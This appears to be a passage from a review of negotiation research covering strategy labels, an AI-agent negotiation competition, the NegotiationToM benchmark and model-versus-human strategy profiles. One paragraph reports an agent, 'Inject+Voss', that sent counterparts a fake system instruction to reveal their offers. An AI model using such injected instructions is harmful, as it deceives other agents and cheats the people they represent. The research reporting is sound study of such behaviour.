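| Self-need | 0.022 | −0.026 | −0.003 | −0.065 | −0.086* |
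| Other-need | −0.045 | −0.174* | −0.176* | −0.118* | −0.113* |

The friendlier strategies went with better ratings but not with more points. Players who made more small talk were slightly more satisfied with the outcome (0.086), and the two players liked each other more. When a player said they could do without an item, the counterpart tended to be more satisfied (0.083) and to like that player more.

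Appeals to fairness were associated with lower points and lower ratings on both sides. Arguments about other people's needs were also associated with lower ratings on both sides, but only the counterpart's points were clearly lower. The speaker scored about the same as other negotiators, and so did not gain the points the counterpart lost.

Chawla and colleagues calculated 49 correlations between strategies and results, and 23 were significant. Chance alone would produce two or three, so the general pattern is probably real, though some of the weaker correlations may not be. The pattern also generally held when they controlled for integrative potential, so the results aren't explained by players who wanted the same items having less to gain from trading and perhaps arguing more.

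Failed negotiations might explain some of these correlations. Only about 3% of the conversations in the full collection ended without a deal, but each failure left the pair with 10 points instead of the 36 or more from a typical deal. If campers tended to complain about fairness shortly before walking away, a dozen such conversations could produce much of the negative correlation between those complaints and joint points. A researcher could check this by recalculating the correlations for completed deals only.

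### Asking about preferences

In the campsite negotiations, the correlation between asking about preferences (elicit-preference) and joint points was only 0.053, which is not significant. This is surprising, because Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators who understood the other side's interests did better. Li and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by John Butler as evidence that negotiators are typically more effective when they share more and better information.

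One explanation is that the label covers only the question, whether or not the counterpart answers honestly or the speaker uses the answer. Campers can also learn each other's priorities without asking, since people often volunteer what they need. All of them had watched a tutorial that recommended discussing preferences, so even those who asked no questions may have exchanged this information. About a sixth of pairs should also have identical rankings, and for them asking cannot raise the joint total.

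One player told the researchers, "The best thing I did was ask him what his preferences were." The counterpart had no interest in firewood, the player's highest priority. The question helped because the counterpart answered honestly and the two players wanted different things.

### Talk and territory in Diplomacy

Players of Diplomacy compete for 34 supply centres, places on the map that each support one army or fleet. A player starts with three or four and needs 18 to win. Li and colleagues correlated the tactics in their 4,000 games with each player's net gain in centres over a game year. All eight correlations were positive, as the middle column shows. The right-hand column comes from a regression, which estimates how each tactic relates to gains when the other tactics and the amount of text stay the same.

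| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Coefficient after allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Game move | 0.236 | 0.54 |
| Rapport | 0.200 | 0.41 |
| Share information | 0.182 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.180 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | 0.179 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | 0.152 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | 0.147 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | 0.127 | −0.05 |

The two columns differ so much because people who write more have more chances to use every tactic. Once the regression allows for length, only rapport and talk about moves still go with larger gains. Li and colleagues conclude that appeals to credibility and reasoning work best and that players distrust emotional ones, but their figures fit this conclusion poorly. Reasoning has a negative coefficient, while rapport, which they class as emotional, has the second-highest positive one.

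The tactics are strongly correlated, so one of them can get a negative coefficient in a regression mainly because it offsets another's. Small changes in the data or the model might reverse the sign, so the negative coefficients don't show that reassuring an ally is harmful.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the tactics could predict if a player would gain centres. Their models, which used message length as well as tactics, were right about 61% of the time, which they compare with 50% for guessing. A fairer baseline is probably 54%, the accuracy of always predicting "no gain", since the precision and recall they report imply that players gained centres in about 46% of cases. They don't report a model that uses length alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining improvement comes from the tactics.

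They then compared eventual winners with randomly chosen losers who held the same number of centres at the time. This control is useful because stronger players have more units to discuss and more people who want to talk to them. Among players with five centres, winners averaged about 20 uses of the tactics a year, compared with 12.5 for losers. The differences were significant for players with four to eight centres, but not for those with three or with nine or more. Because the comparison adds all eight tactics together, it mainly shows that winners communicated more and doesn't identify a winning style.

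### A competition among AI negotiators

Vaccaro and colleagues studied the instructions that people wrote for AI agents rather than the strategies in individual messages. Including a preliminary round, 278 people took part in their competition, and the agents held 180,098 negotiations. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In the final round, the agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair. Each agent met all 196 others in both roles, so none could do well just by drawing easy opponents.

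Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness in pursuing one's own interests). One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the instructions, and those scores mostly agreed with the model's.

In the rental negotiations, warm agents scored lower per deal but reached enough extra deals to score higher overall. According to the regression, an agent that scored 50 points higher on warmth would earn about 90 fewer points per deal but about 226 more points per negotiation on average. A failed negotiation was worth 500 points, a typical deal was worth roughly 2,700 to each side, and 37% of these negotiations failed, so avoiding a failure was worth much more than improving the terms. Warmth would have been less of an advantage if a failed negotiation had been worth more.

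Warm agents may have scored lower per deal because they completed low-scoring deals with difficult counterparts, where colder agents reached no agreement, rather than because they conceded more. Comparing only completed deals doesn't account for this difference. Warmth had no significant relationship with the joint value of completed deals, so warm agents created more value overall mainly by reaching agreement more often.

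The results for dominance were less consistent. Dominant agents got better prices for the chair, but not for a table in the preliminary round. Dominance was not significantly related to the agreement rate in any of the four exercises, although Vaccaro and colleagues write that it increases the risk of ending without a deal. Warmth and dominance together accounted for 1% or less of the variation in points or prices between individual negotiations.

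MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away from it, so it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned by listening to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well for both itself and its counterparts. A scheme that classed its friendly messages as prosocial would miss its aim of getting as much as possible for itself.

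Some successful methods would be even harder to detect with strategy labels. The agent that earned the most points in the multi-issue negotiations analysed its goals, limits and likely trades before negotiating, and kept this analysis hidden. Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list the offers they planned to make, including their best and final one. An annotator might reasonably label this as a question about preferences, but it worked because language models tend to follow instructions, and a person would probably not have complied. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12%.

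Research on people has produced mixed results on whether warmth helps negotiators. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, describe one study in which a warm style led to worse results in distributive negotiations, where the parties divide a fixed amount, and another in which strategic displays of positive emotion helped negotiators close deals and win concessions. In a third, agreeable and extraverted people were at a disadvantage in distributive negotiations, but not when the parties could create value through trades. The effect of warmth may also depend on power. Curhan told Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, that a negotiator with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side is cold or disrespectful.

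### Why a correlation may not reflect skill

Sometimes negotiators use a strategy because the deal is already going badly. A camper who says "That would leave me with no water" is probably reacting to a bad offer. But the counterparts of players who made such complaints scored slightly less than usual, and they should have scored more if only losing players complained. The campsite figures fit better with long disputes that ended badly for both sides. In that case, the appeal to fairness would be a result of the dispute, and avoiding the word "fair" would not have improved the deal.

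The same problem affects the competition's results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents that expressed more gratitude reached more deals, but negotiators also thank each other because they have just reached a deal. Longer conversations were less likely to end in a deal, perhaps because agents that can't agree keep talking.

A negotiator's strategies also depend on the counterpart. In the campsite negotiations, the two players' use of small talk had a correlation of 0.769, and the correlations for the other six strategies ranged from 0.168 to 0.355. Players were also more likely to belittle a counterpart's needs when the counterpart had argued for those needs (correlation 0.235). A count of a negotiator's strategies therefore partly reflects who the counterpart was. Chawla and colleagues suggest that automated negotiators could benefit from matching a counterpart's prosocial strategies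 but not the proself ones. The advice is plausible, but the correlations can't show whether following it would improve results.

A third factor can produce both the talk and the success. Two Diplomacy players with a strong alliance have many moves to coordinate and also tend to gain territory. In one exchange that Li and colleagues present as successful persuasion, Turkey admitted to having betrayed Russia earlier, proposed a joint plan, and argued that the other powers would only use Russia. Russia followed the plan on the next turn. The message combined several tactics, so it is impossible to tell which mattered. Russia also had a good military reason to agree, because a Turkish army supported its attack on Moscow.

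Experience and effort could have a similar effect. A keen player may write more messages and also plan better moves. In the competition, people chose their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may also have given better instructions on other matters. Dividing each count by the number of messages would correct for some of the differences in talkativeness, but not for differences in planning.

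Counts also ignore timing. Suppose two campers each ask one question about preferences and say once that they don't need firewood, so their label counts are identical. The one who asks the question first may learn that the neighbour badly wants firewood, and can then request water in return. The other gives up the firewood before finding out what it is worth. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research in which negotiators who moved from positive to negative emotion won larger concessions than those who were negative throughout, a difference that depends partly on order.

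Researchers can reduce some of these problems without running a new experiment. They could compare moments when similar offers are on the table and check whether the next offer improves more after an appeal to fairness than after another kind of message. This would avoid comparing a camper who is losing with one who is winning. But someone would have to annotate the offers, which the campsite labels leave out, and the campers might still differ in unmeasured ways.

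### Assigning strategies at random

The best way to test whether a strategy works is to decide at random who uses it. A researcher could give an AI agent the same rankings and the same counterpart in many negotiations, and tell it to appeal to fairness in a random half of them. Strategy labels could then be used to check whether the agent followed the instruction. The comparison should include failed negotiations, since the strategy may affect which ones end in a deal. Reliably detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take about 400 negotiations in each half, which would cost far less with AI agents than with people.

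Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments of this kind, with agents set to different levels of warmth and dominance. They argue that people interpret such instructions differently and adapt to their counterpart, while AI agents can keep to an assigned style more consistently. They also warn that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not have the same effect as raising it from 70 to 80, and that results may vary between models. An instruction to be warm can also change several behaviours at once, including how many questions an agent asks and how readily it concedes.

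Some experiments already control what agents do or the conditions they face. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested every combination of buyer type, who made the first proposal and how patient the parties were. It ran each of the 16 combinations 15 times with each of nine models, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. The design can show how these conditions affect the deals, but it doesn't test individual strategies. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites a more direct test, NegotiationArena (2024), in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate could improve an agent's payoff by 20%.

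However, changing how an agent talks doesn't always change the deal. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) required agents to state what they wanted in return for a concession before making each offer. The agents' individual turns looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

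## Testing whether models can read a negotiation

An agent has to infer what the other side wants from what they say before it can choose a useful strategy. NegotiationToM, the 2024 benchmark that converts the campsite strategy labels into intentions, tests this skill separately from bargaining. A model reads part of a conversation between two campers and answers multiple-choice questions about both.

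### The questions and the answer key

Chan and colleagues took 395 campsite conversations and cut each one off after every round, a round being one message from each camper. An average conversation has six rounds, so this produced 2,380 partial conversations. For every message, there are three kinds of question about the camper who wrote it:

- Desire: how does this camper rank food, water and firewood?
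- Belief: how does this camper think the other one ranks them?
- Intention: which of nine intentions does the message express? There can be more than one.

The desire and belief questions each have three parts, for the highest, middle and lowest priority. Each part has four options: the three items and "not given". A model gives seven answers per message in all, but the published total of about 13,800 questions counts each kind of question once per message (4,618 messages times three).

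The desire questions are about what a camper has revealed so far, which Chan and colleagues call local desire. They distinguish it from global desire, the ranking the camper received before the game. In one conversation, the first camper suggests working together and asks what the other is most interested in. The second wants firewood to keep a dog warm and asks what the first needs. The correct answer so far is firewood, "not given", "not given" for the second camper, and "not given" in all three parts for the first. A model that guesses the rest of either ranking is wrong, even if the guess matches the camper's global desire.

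The third round of the conversation about the nearby forest has a complete set of answers. The first camper says that, with the forest so close, their group would be more interested in having enough food than firewood. The second really needs food too, doesn't care much for water, and proposes to take three firewood, two food and one water. The correct answers are:

| Question | First camper | Second camper |
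|---|---|---|
| Desire | Food, water, firewood | Food, firewood, water |
| Belief about the other | Food, firewood, water | Food, water, firewood |
| Intention | Describe need, no need | Describe need, no need |

In this round and the other three that Chan and colleagues print, each camper's belief about what the other wants matches what the other does want. Both campers see the same messages as the model, so their beliefs about each other will usually match what an outside reader would conclude. Classic tests of theory of mind avoid this by giving one character less information than the reader. In the Sally–Anne test, Anne moves an object while Sally isn't looking, and the right answer depends on realising that Sally still thinks it is in the old place. The campsite questions seldom require a model to keep track of who knows what, so the belief questions may add little to the desire questions.

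### Exact match, the "all" score and consistency

The main measure for desire and belief is exact match, the share of cases in which a model gets all three priorities right. A model that identifies a camper's favourite item but swaps the other two gets no credit, although the favourite is usually the most useful thing for a negotiator to know.

Intention questions can have several correct answers, so Chan and colleagues use F1 scores. Micro F1 pools the answers for all the labels, which gives common labels more weight. Macro F1 calculates a score for each label and averages them, so the rare label "undermine requirements" counts as much as "describe need". Suppose a model assigns three intentions to the second camper's message in the table: describe need, no need and build rapport. Two of the three are right and no correct intention is missing, so the F1 score for that message alone would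 be 0.8.

The stricter "all" score is the share of messages for which a model gets the desire, belief and intention all correct. The extra "build rapport" label would make the whole message count as a failure.

Consistency is the share of conversations in which a model answers every desire question correctly in every round. A separate figure covers belief questions. To be consistent, a model needs to recognise both when a camper has revealed something new and when nothing has changed.

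### The results in 2024

Chan and colleagues tested six models with three types of prompt. One asked for only the answer, one asked the model to think step by step, and one included a few worked examples. The table shows the step-by-step results for four of the models, as percentages.

| | Desire | Belief | Intention (micro F1) | All | Consistency: desire | Consistency: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
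| Llama 2 70B | 30.3 | 24.2 | 30.6 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 28.5 | 21.0 | 36.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50.1 | 40.5 | 39.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 | 58.2 | 34.9 | 2.8 | 17.7 | 14.2 |
| People | 91.1 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 43.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 |

GPT-4 was the best model at inferring preferences and Claude 2.1 was the best at identifying intentions, but both were far behind people. GPT-4 tracked both campers' desires correctly throughout only 70 of the 395 conversations. Step-by-step reasoning helped some of the weaker models a lot, raising Claude 1.3's desire score from 26% to 45%, but it barely changed GPT-4's.

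Three computer science students answered each question, and the human scores are based on their majority answers. A majority of three is usually more accurate than one reader, so a single student would probably have scored lower.

People's scores for desire and belief are identical to two decimal places, as one would expect if the two questions nearly always have the same answers. The models nearly always did worse on belief. The phrasing may be why, since the belief prompt asks for "the high preference for items Agent 1 thinks Agent 2 is".

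Kwon and colleagues ran 35 tests covering all the stages of a typical negotiation, and they also found that GPT-4 did best on many of them. It had trouble making subjective assessments and writing replies that both suited the conversation and helped its own position. NegotiationToM does not test how well models write replies.

### How the wording changes the score

Chan and colleagues tried three ways of asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 about preferences. The main results come from the first format in the table.

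| Format | GPT-4: desire | GPT-4: belief | ChatGPT: desire | ChatGPT: belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three priorities in one prompt | 62.8 | 57.6 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| A separate prompt for each priority | 40.0 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 11.7 |
| A choice of 22 complete rankings | 20.1 | 16.8 | 2.9 | 9.2 |

GPT-4's desire score was three times as high in the best format as in the worst. The formats used the same conversations, so a poor understanding of the campers can't be the only reason for the lower scores. ChatGPT scored 2.9%, below the 4.5% expected from choosing at random among 22 rankings.

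Chan and colleagues noticed that the models often failed to reason by elimination. GPT-4 might correctly say that a camper ranked water highest and food lowest, then answer "not given" for the middle priority, although only firewood was left. Asking about all three together seems to have reduced this problem.

The list of 22 rankings may have made it worse. The prompt illustrates the format with a camper whose highest priority is "not given", whose middle priority is water and whose lowest is food. That answer makes no sense, because the highest priority would have to be firewood. Six of the 22 options have the same fault.

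### Typical errors

The models also made the opposite mistake. In a sample of 1,000 responses, Chan and colleagues found that the most common error on desire and belief was choosing the wrong items, for instance by naming one when the camper hadn't yet revealed a preference. In a real negotiation, an agent that did this might stop asking questions too early. Most models made the error less often when they reasoned step by step.

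The models tended to select too many intentions. When Claude 1.3 answered without reasoning, its F1 score for "no intention" was only 2, although nearly a third of the messages in the campsite corpus have no strategy label. With step-by-step reasoning, the score rose to 40. The Llama models sometimes repeated the question instead of answering it.

The next table gives the highest F1 score any of the six models achieved for each intention, with or without step-by-step reasoning. It also gives the scores of the small BERT classifier that Chawla and colleagues trained in 2021, and rough scores for one of their annotators measured against another, converted from their agreement statistics as before.

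| Intention | Best LLM in 2024 | BERT classifier | One annotator against another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build rapport | 62 | 83 | 85 |
| Describe need | 61 | 75–79 | 80–90 |
| Call out fairness | 46 | 66 | 66 |
| Discover preference | 41 | 82 | 79 |
| No intention | 40 | – | – |
| Show empathy | 30 | – | 45 |
| Promote coordination | 28 | – | 49 |
| No need | 28 | 46 | 78 |
| Undermine requirements | 17 | 47 | 73 |

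BERT did better than all of the LLMs on every label it was trained to recognise, although it is a much less capable model in general. This was because it had been trained on thousands of labelled campsite messages, while the LLMs were given only a one-line description of each intention, which didn't specify where the annotators had drawn the boundaries. Seven worked examples raised GPT-4's micro F1 from 30 to 35, slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did. A low intention score in this test therefore partly reflects a lack of information about the annotators' conventions.

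### Supplying the beliefs and desires

Chan and colleagues tested whether models recognise campers' strategies better when given the campers' preferences. Using the original campsite strategy labels, they first gave six models the conversation and definitions of the labels, then added the preferences annotated for both campers. All six improved, by about 3 to 7.5 points of micro F1. Claude 2.1 gained most, going from 27.1 to 34.6, and GPT-4 went from 26.3 to 32.7.

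Preferences would plausibly help. If neither camper has revealed a ranking, for example, a question about supplies is probably an attempt to discover one. But the second prompt also told the model to imagine being the camper and to use both preference orders in its answer, and some of the improvement may have come from those instructions. A fairer comparison would have kept the instructions in both prompts and changed only the preferences.

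Even with this help, Claude scored lower than the 37.5 it got on the ordinary intention questions without reasoning. The strategy questions were harder in that they kept self-need and other-need separate.

### Newer models and other languages

*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translates samples from three theory-of-mind benchmarks into Chinese, German, French and Japanese. The negotiation part uses 300 dialogues from NegotiationToM, with 1,758 questions in each language. GPT-4o produced the translations, and native speakers corrected them. The table shows exact-match scores for desire, then belief. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reasoned step by step, while the other two models received the ordinary prompt.

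| Model | English | Chinese | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.5 / 62.8 | 57.8 / 52.6 | 63.7 / 57.3 | 62.5 / 52.2 | 55.2 / 52.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.7 / 63.3 | 58.8 / 54.1 | 64.2 / 61.3 | 56.8 / 55.2 | 56.5 / 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 / 51.7 | 42.6 / 40.4 | 53.5 / 52.8 | 53.3 / 47.0 | 51.5 / 44.2 |

In English, the best scores on desire and belief are only 3 to 5 points above GPT-4's in 2024, and the new test uses a smaller sample, so differences that small mean little. Intention improved more, with all three models reaching a micro F1 of about 50, compared with the earlier best of 40. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4.

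Asking Qwen3 to think step by step raised its English desire score from 54 to 67 and its belief score from 48 to 63. The same instruction slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores.

All three models did worse in Chinese and Japanese than in English, including those made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Chan, Yim and colleagues conclude that most models lack a theory of mind that works across languages. Their evidence for this is stronger in another part of the benchmark, where models answered factual questions about a conversation well in every language but did much worse on questions about beliefs. The negotiation part has no factual questions for comparison. Its answer key also comes from the English originals, and a small change in emphasis during translation could make a camper's second priority harder to identify.

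Scores from different studies can be hard to compare even in English. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) used NegotiationToM to study where small models represent other people's mental states. Before any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 38% on desire and 22% on belief, compared with 13% and 7% in the *XToM* tests. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The two studies used different prompts and samples, and possibly different scoring rules.

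The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published NegotiationToM scores. The older results don't establish what those models can do, particularly because better reasoning or clearer instructions could fix errors like elimination and over-selecting labels.

### How much of the gap is due to the answer key

People got all three answers right for only 44% of messages, so a model with an "all" score of 44% does as well as people. The human score is low mostly because of the intention questions. People were right about desire for 91% of messages and about belief for 91%, so they got both right for at least 82%. They therefore matched the full set of intentions for at most 62% of messages.

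Intentions also dominate the models' "all" scores. GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 by 13 points on desire and 18 on belief, but Claude had the higher "all" score because it did better on intentions. A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands preferences would learn more from the separate scores.

The key also keeps "show empathy" and "promote coordination", the labels on which the original annotators agreed least, although Chan and colleagues reprint the low agreement figures in an appendix. People's macro F1 of 85 is therefore surprisingly high. The agreement between Chawla and colleagues' annotators implies scores below 50 for empathy and coordination and mostly between 65 and 90 for the other labels, an average of around 70. Taking the majority of three answers would remove some of the students' mistakes, but not mistakes in the key. The agreement figures may also be too low, since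 they come from only ten conversations. A breakdown of people's scores by label would help to explain the high average, but Chan and colleagues don't give one.

However, the unreliable labels don't explain most of the gap between the 2024 models and people. The models also did badly on labels that annotators applied consistently, such as "discover preference". For desire and belief, the students answered essentially the same questions as the models and matched the key 91% of the time, so most of those answers must be recoverable from the text.

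### Agreeing with readers and finding the true ranking

The key for desire and belief records only how readers understood the conversation, so a model can match it without finding a camper's true ranking. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, Cui and Lin (2026) instead test whether models can predict the counterpart's true ranking from a partial conversation. A 70-billion-parameter model with a detailed prompt had an exact-match score of 37%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six possible rankings. An 8-billion-parameter model they trained on the task scored 54%. RoBERTa, a small model similar to BERT, had reached 49% in 2022 after training on campsite and other negotiation data. As with the strategy labels, training on this kind of conversation helped more than model size did.

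These percentages are not comparable with NegotiationToM's. A model that must always name a complete ranking will often be wrong early in a conversation, when even a perfect reader could only guess. NegotiationToM gives credit for recognising when there isn't enough information yet, which is a useful skill in a negotiator. Scoring against the true rankings is a better test of whether a model could work out what to offer. A study could use both, by checking first whether the model can tell how much the conversation has revealed and then whether its best guess is right.

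### Whether models had seen the conversations before

The campsite corpus was public before most of these models existed, so it might have been in their training data. To check, Chan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 the beginnings of 100 conversations and asked for the next message exactly as it appears in the corpus. Neither model reproduced any of the messages. In the conversation about the dog, the real camper could do without extra water and offered to trade two packages of it. GPT-4 wrote that the camper had plenty of food, and ChatGPT mentioned hiking equipment, which isn't part of the game.

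Chan, Yim and colleagues ran similar checks on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in all five languages and again found no matches for the negotiations. The same method did find matches for ToMi, an older benchmark of short stories. In English, 36 of 100 attempts with GPT-4o and 30 of 100 with DeepSeek R1 produced text that overlapped with ToMi. Because the method can detect memorised text, the negative result for the negotiations is more convincing. However, it would miss a model that had learned from the conversations or their labels but could not recite them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule this out unless developers publish their training data.

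### Watching without bargaining

Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that NegotiationToM is a passive benchmark. The model observes two other people and never has to decide what to ask or offer. As a next step, they propose having models negotiate with each other and choose a strategy based on the desires, beliefs and intentions they infer.

An observer knows neither side's ranking, while a negotiator knows their own and only has to discover the other side's. A negotiator can also ask a question when something is unclear. But the campers in the recorded conversations have already asked the useful questions, and a model that reads their answers well might not have thought to ask those questions itself.

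*PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticises NegotiationToM for covering only bargaining over food, water and firewood. It also says that such benchmarks often don't test whether a model can use its understanding of people to predict what they will do. Its benchmark uses 525 LLM-written conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. Besides questions about desire, belief and intention, it asks which strategy the persuader will use next. GPT-4o got 73% of these strategy questions right, compared with 87% for people and 25% for guessing. It did worse at identifying the persuader's current intention, scoring 46% to people's 78%. Predicting the next strategy from a list is closer to choosing one than answering questions about mental states is, but a wrong answer still has no effect on the rest of the conversation.

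A model may also infer a preference correctly but fail to act on it. In an example from Li, Shi and Deng, a model recognises that a camper wants firewood but offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. It makes a suitable offer when the prompt tells it to consider the camper's mental state. A multiple-choice test would count the model as successful in both cases.

Other researchers therefore test what models infer while they bargain. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), for example, explicit training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at inferring preferences to between 63% and 71%, depending on the training environment.

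## Comparing the strategies of models and people

Researchers can also use strategy labels to describe how a model negotiates. They label its messages, summarise the labels in a profile, and compare it with the profile of people in the same situation. They can then detect habits that a score would miss, such as never reassuring an ally.

### From labels to a profile

Li and colleagues built such profiles with their eight Diplomacy tactics. For each exchange, they converted their LLM judge's yes-or-no answers into 1s and 0s and divided these by the number of sentences. They then averaged the results over all the exchanges to produce a vector of eight numbers.

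They measure how far a model's profile, m, is from the human average, h, in two ways. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

Euclidean distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₈ − h₈)²]

Cosine distance compares only the proportions in which the two use the tactics:

cosine distance = 1 − (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + m₈h₈) ÷ (|m| × |h|)

Here |m| is √(m₁² + m₂² + … + m₈²), and likewise for |h|. Both distances are 0 when the profiles are identical. An invented example with three tactics shows how they can disagree:

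| | Game move | Rapport | Reassurance | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

For model B, the Euclidean distance is √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.22 ÷ (0.5 × 0.458), or 0.04. Model B is closer to people by Euclidean distance, although it never offers reassurance. Model A is closer by cosine distance because it uses the tactics in the same proportions as people, though half as often per sentence.

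Dividing tactic counts by the number of sentences makes a wordy model look as if it uses fewer tactics. The judge gives at most one yes per tactic in an exchange, so a four-sentence reply can't score above 0.25 for reassurance even if every sentence is reassuring. Model A might therefore differ from people only in writing replies that are twice as long. Cosine distance avoids this problem only if the extra length lowers all the rates in the same proportion.

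### Writing replies for Diplomacy players

Li and colleagues compared models with people using 1,000 negotiation phases from human games. In each phase, a model replaced one of the players and replied to the partner's last message. The prompt included the board state, the previous orders and the earlier conversation. The comparison is close because the model and the person were responding to the same situation, but it can't show how a model builds or loses trust over a whole game.

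The three open models tested were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to reason step by step, and Mistral's larger Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters. Magistral's use of strategies was closest to that of people. The DeepSeek version differed most, especially in talk about moves and information about other players. All three models used personal thoughts and reassurance less than people did.

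Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on mathematics and coding may have limited the DeepSeek model's ability to imitate human negotiators. But Magistral is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. Magistral is three times as large as the DeepSeek model, and three models are too few to separate the effects of size and training.

The messages show differences that the eight labels don't capture. The models gave formulaic assurances and tended to sound confident and formal, while people hedged, teased and complained. One player, annoyed with England, wrote, "as long as they die, I'm content." A judge might label both this and a polite remark about feeling concerned as personal thoughts.

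### Training on successful players

To make the models more like people, Li and colleagues trained them on 18,420 human turns from phases in which the player gained supply centres. All three profiles moved closer to the human average, especially on rapport, compliments and apologies, though the figures for compliments and apologies are less certain because of the apparent mix-up between those labels. Gaps remained for personal thoughts and reassurance. Cosine distance improved only slightly, by 2.2% for the DeepSeek model and 0.7% for Magistral.

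Li and colleagues also counted words associated with credibility, reasoning and emotion. Word use changed significantly after training in seven of the nine comparisons (three models and three kinds of word), moving towards human usage in four and away from it in three. Magistral's use of both credibility and reasoning words became less like people's, so a model can move closer to the human mix of tactics while its vocabulary becomes less human.

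The training data came from players who were gaining territory, but the distance measure used human messages in general, so a smaller distance doesn't show that a model learned what successful players do differently. Li and colleagues didn't have the trained models play any games, so nobody knows whether they would win more often.

In one printed reply, the DeepSeek model, after training, told an ally that it would move an army from Belgium to Moscow and a fleet from Kiel to St. Petersburg. Neither move is possible in one turn. An army can only cross the map quickly if fleets carry it between coasts, and Moscow has no coast. The judge would presumably still count the message as talk about moves, just as it would count a message with a sound plan.

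### Allowing for differences between people

A distance is easier to interpret if researchers also know how much people differ from each other. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation using 248 human role-plays of a dispute over an online purchase, in which the buyer of a sports jersey and the seller argue over a refund, a bad review and an apology. The study also ran 250 conversations between copies of each of four models, giving the agents personalities that matched the distribution among the people.

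The study's labels show whether a speaker appeals to interests (what each side needs), rights (rules and standards) or power (threats and pressure). The study compared the mix of labels in pairs of conversations using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Pairs of human conversations had an average divergence of 0.127. A model's score was the difference between 0.127 and the average divergence of its conversations from the human ones.

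The gap was only 0.018 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its conversations differed from human ones about as much as human ones differed from each other. For the other three models, two from OpenAI and one from Google, the gap was between 0.10 and 0.13. But Claude was the least human-like in anger, expressing more than twice as much as people did. GPT-4.1 was closest to people on anger and on most measures of language.

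### Haggling over a house

A profile based on strategy labels leaves out the offers, which Shah and colleagues studied in their house-price negotiations. They fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The tanh function produces an S shape, so the curve can start flat, move quickly and then level off. Here x is the turn number, a is the pace of the concessions, b is half the total distance the negotiator moves, c controls when the fastest movement comes, and d is the centre of the curve. From the pace and the number of turns, T, they calculated a rigidity index:

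rigidity = 1 − 1.32 ÷ (|a| × T)

An index near 1 means the negotiator made most of the concession in a short burst, and one near 0 means the negotiator conceded more steadily. The table gives median results for negotiations in ordinary language, where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both sides. Each model negotiated with copies of itself.

| | Deal price | Centre of buyer's curve | Centre of seller's curve | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
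|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

Typically, people settled in the middle and two of the models settled at the seller's minimum. Some model sellers revealed that minimum early, against their instructions. Shah and colleagues call the centre of the curve an "anchor" and describe it as the opening offer, but it can't be the opening offer for people, because buyers would then have started higher than sellers. The table therefore doesn't show that human negotiators opened with moderate offers.

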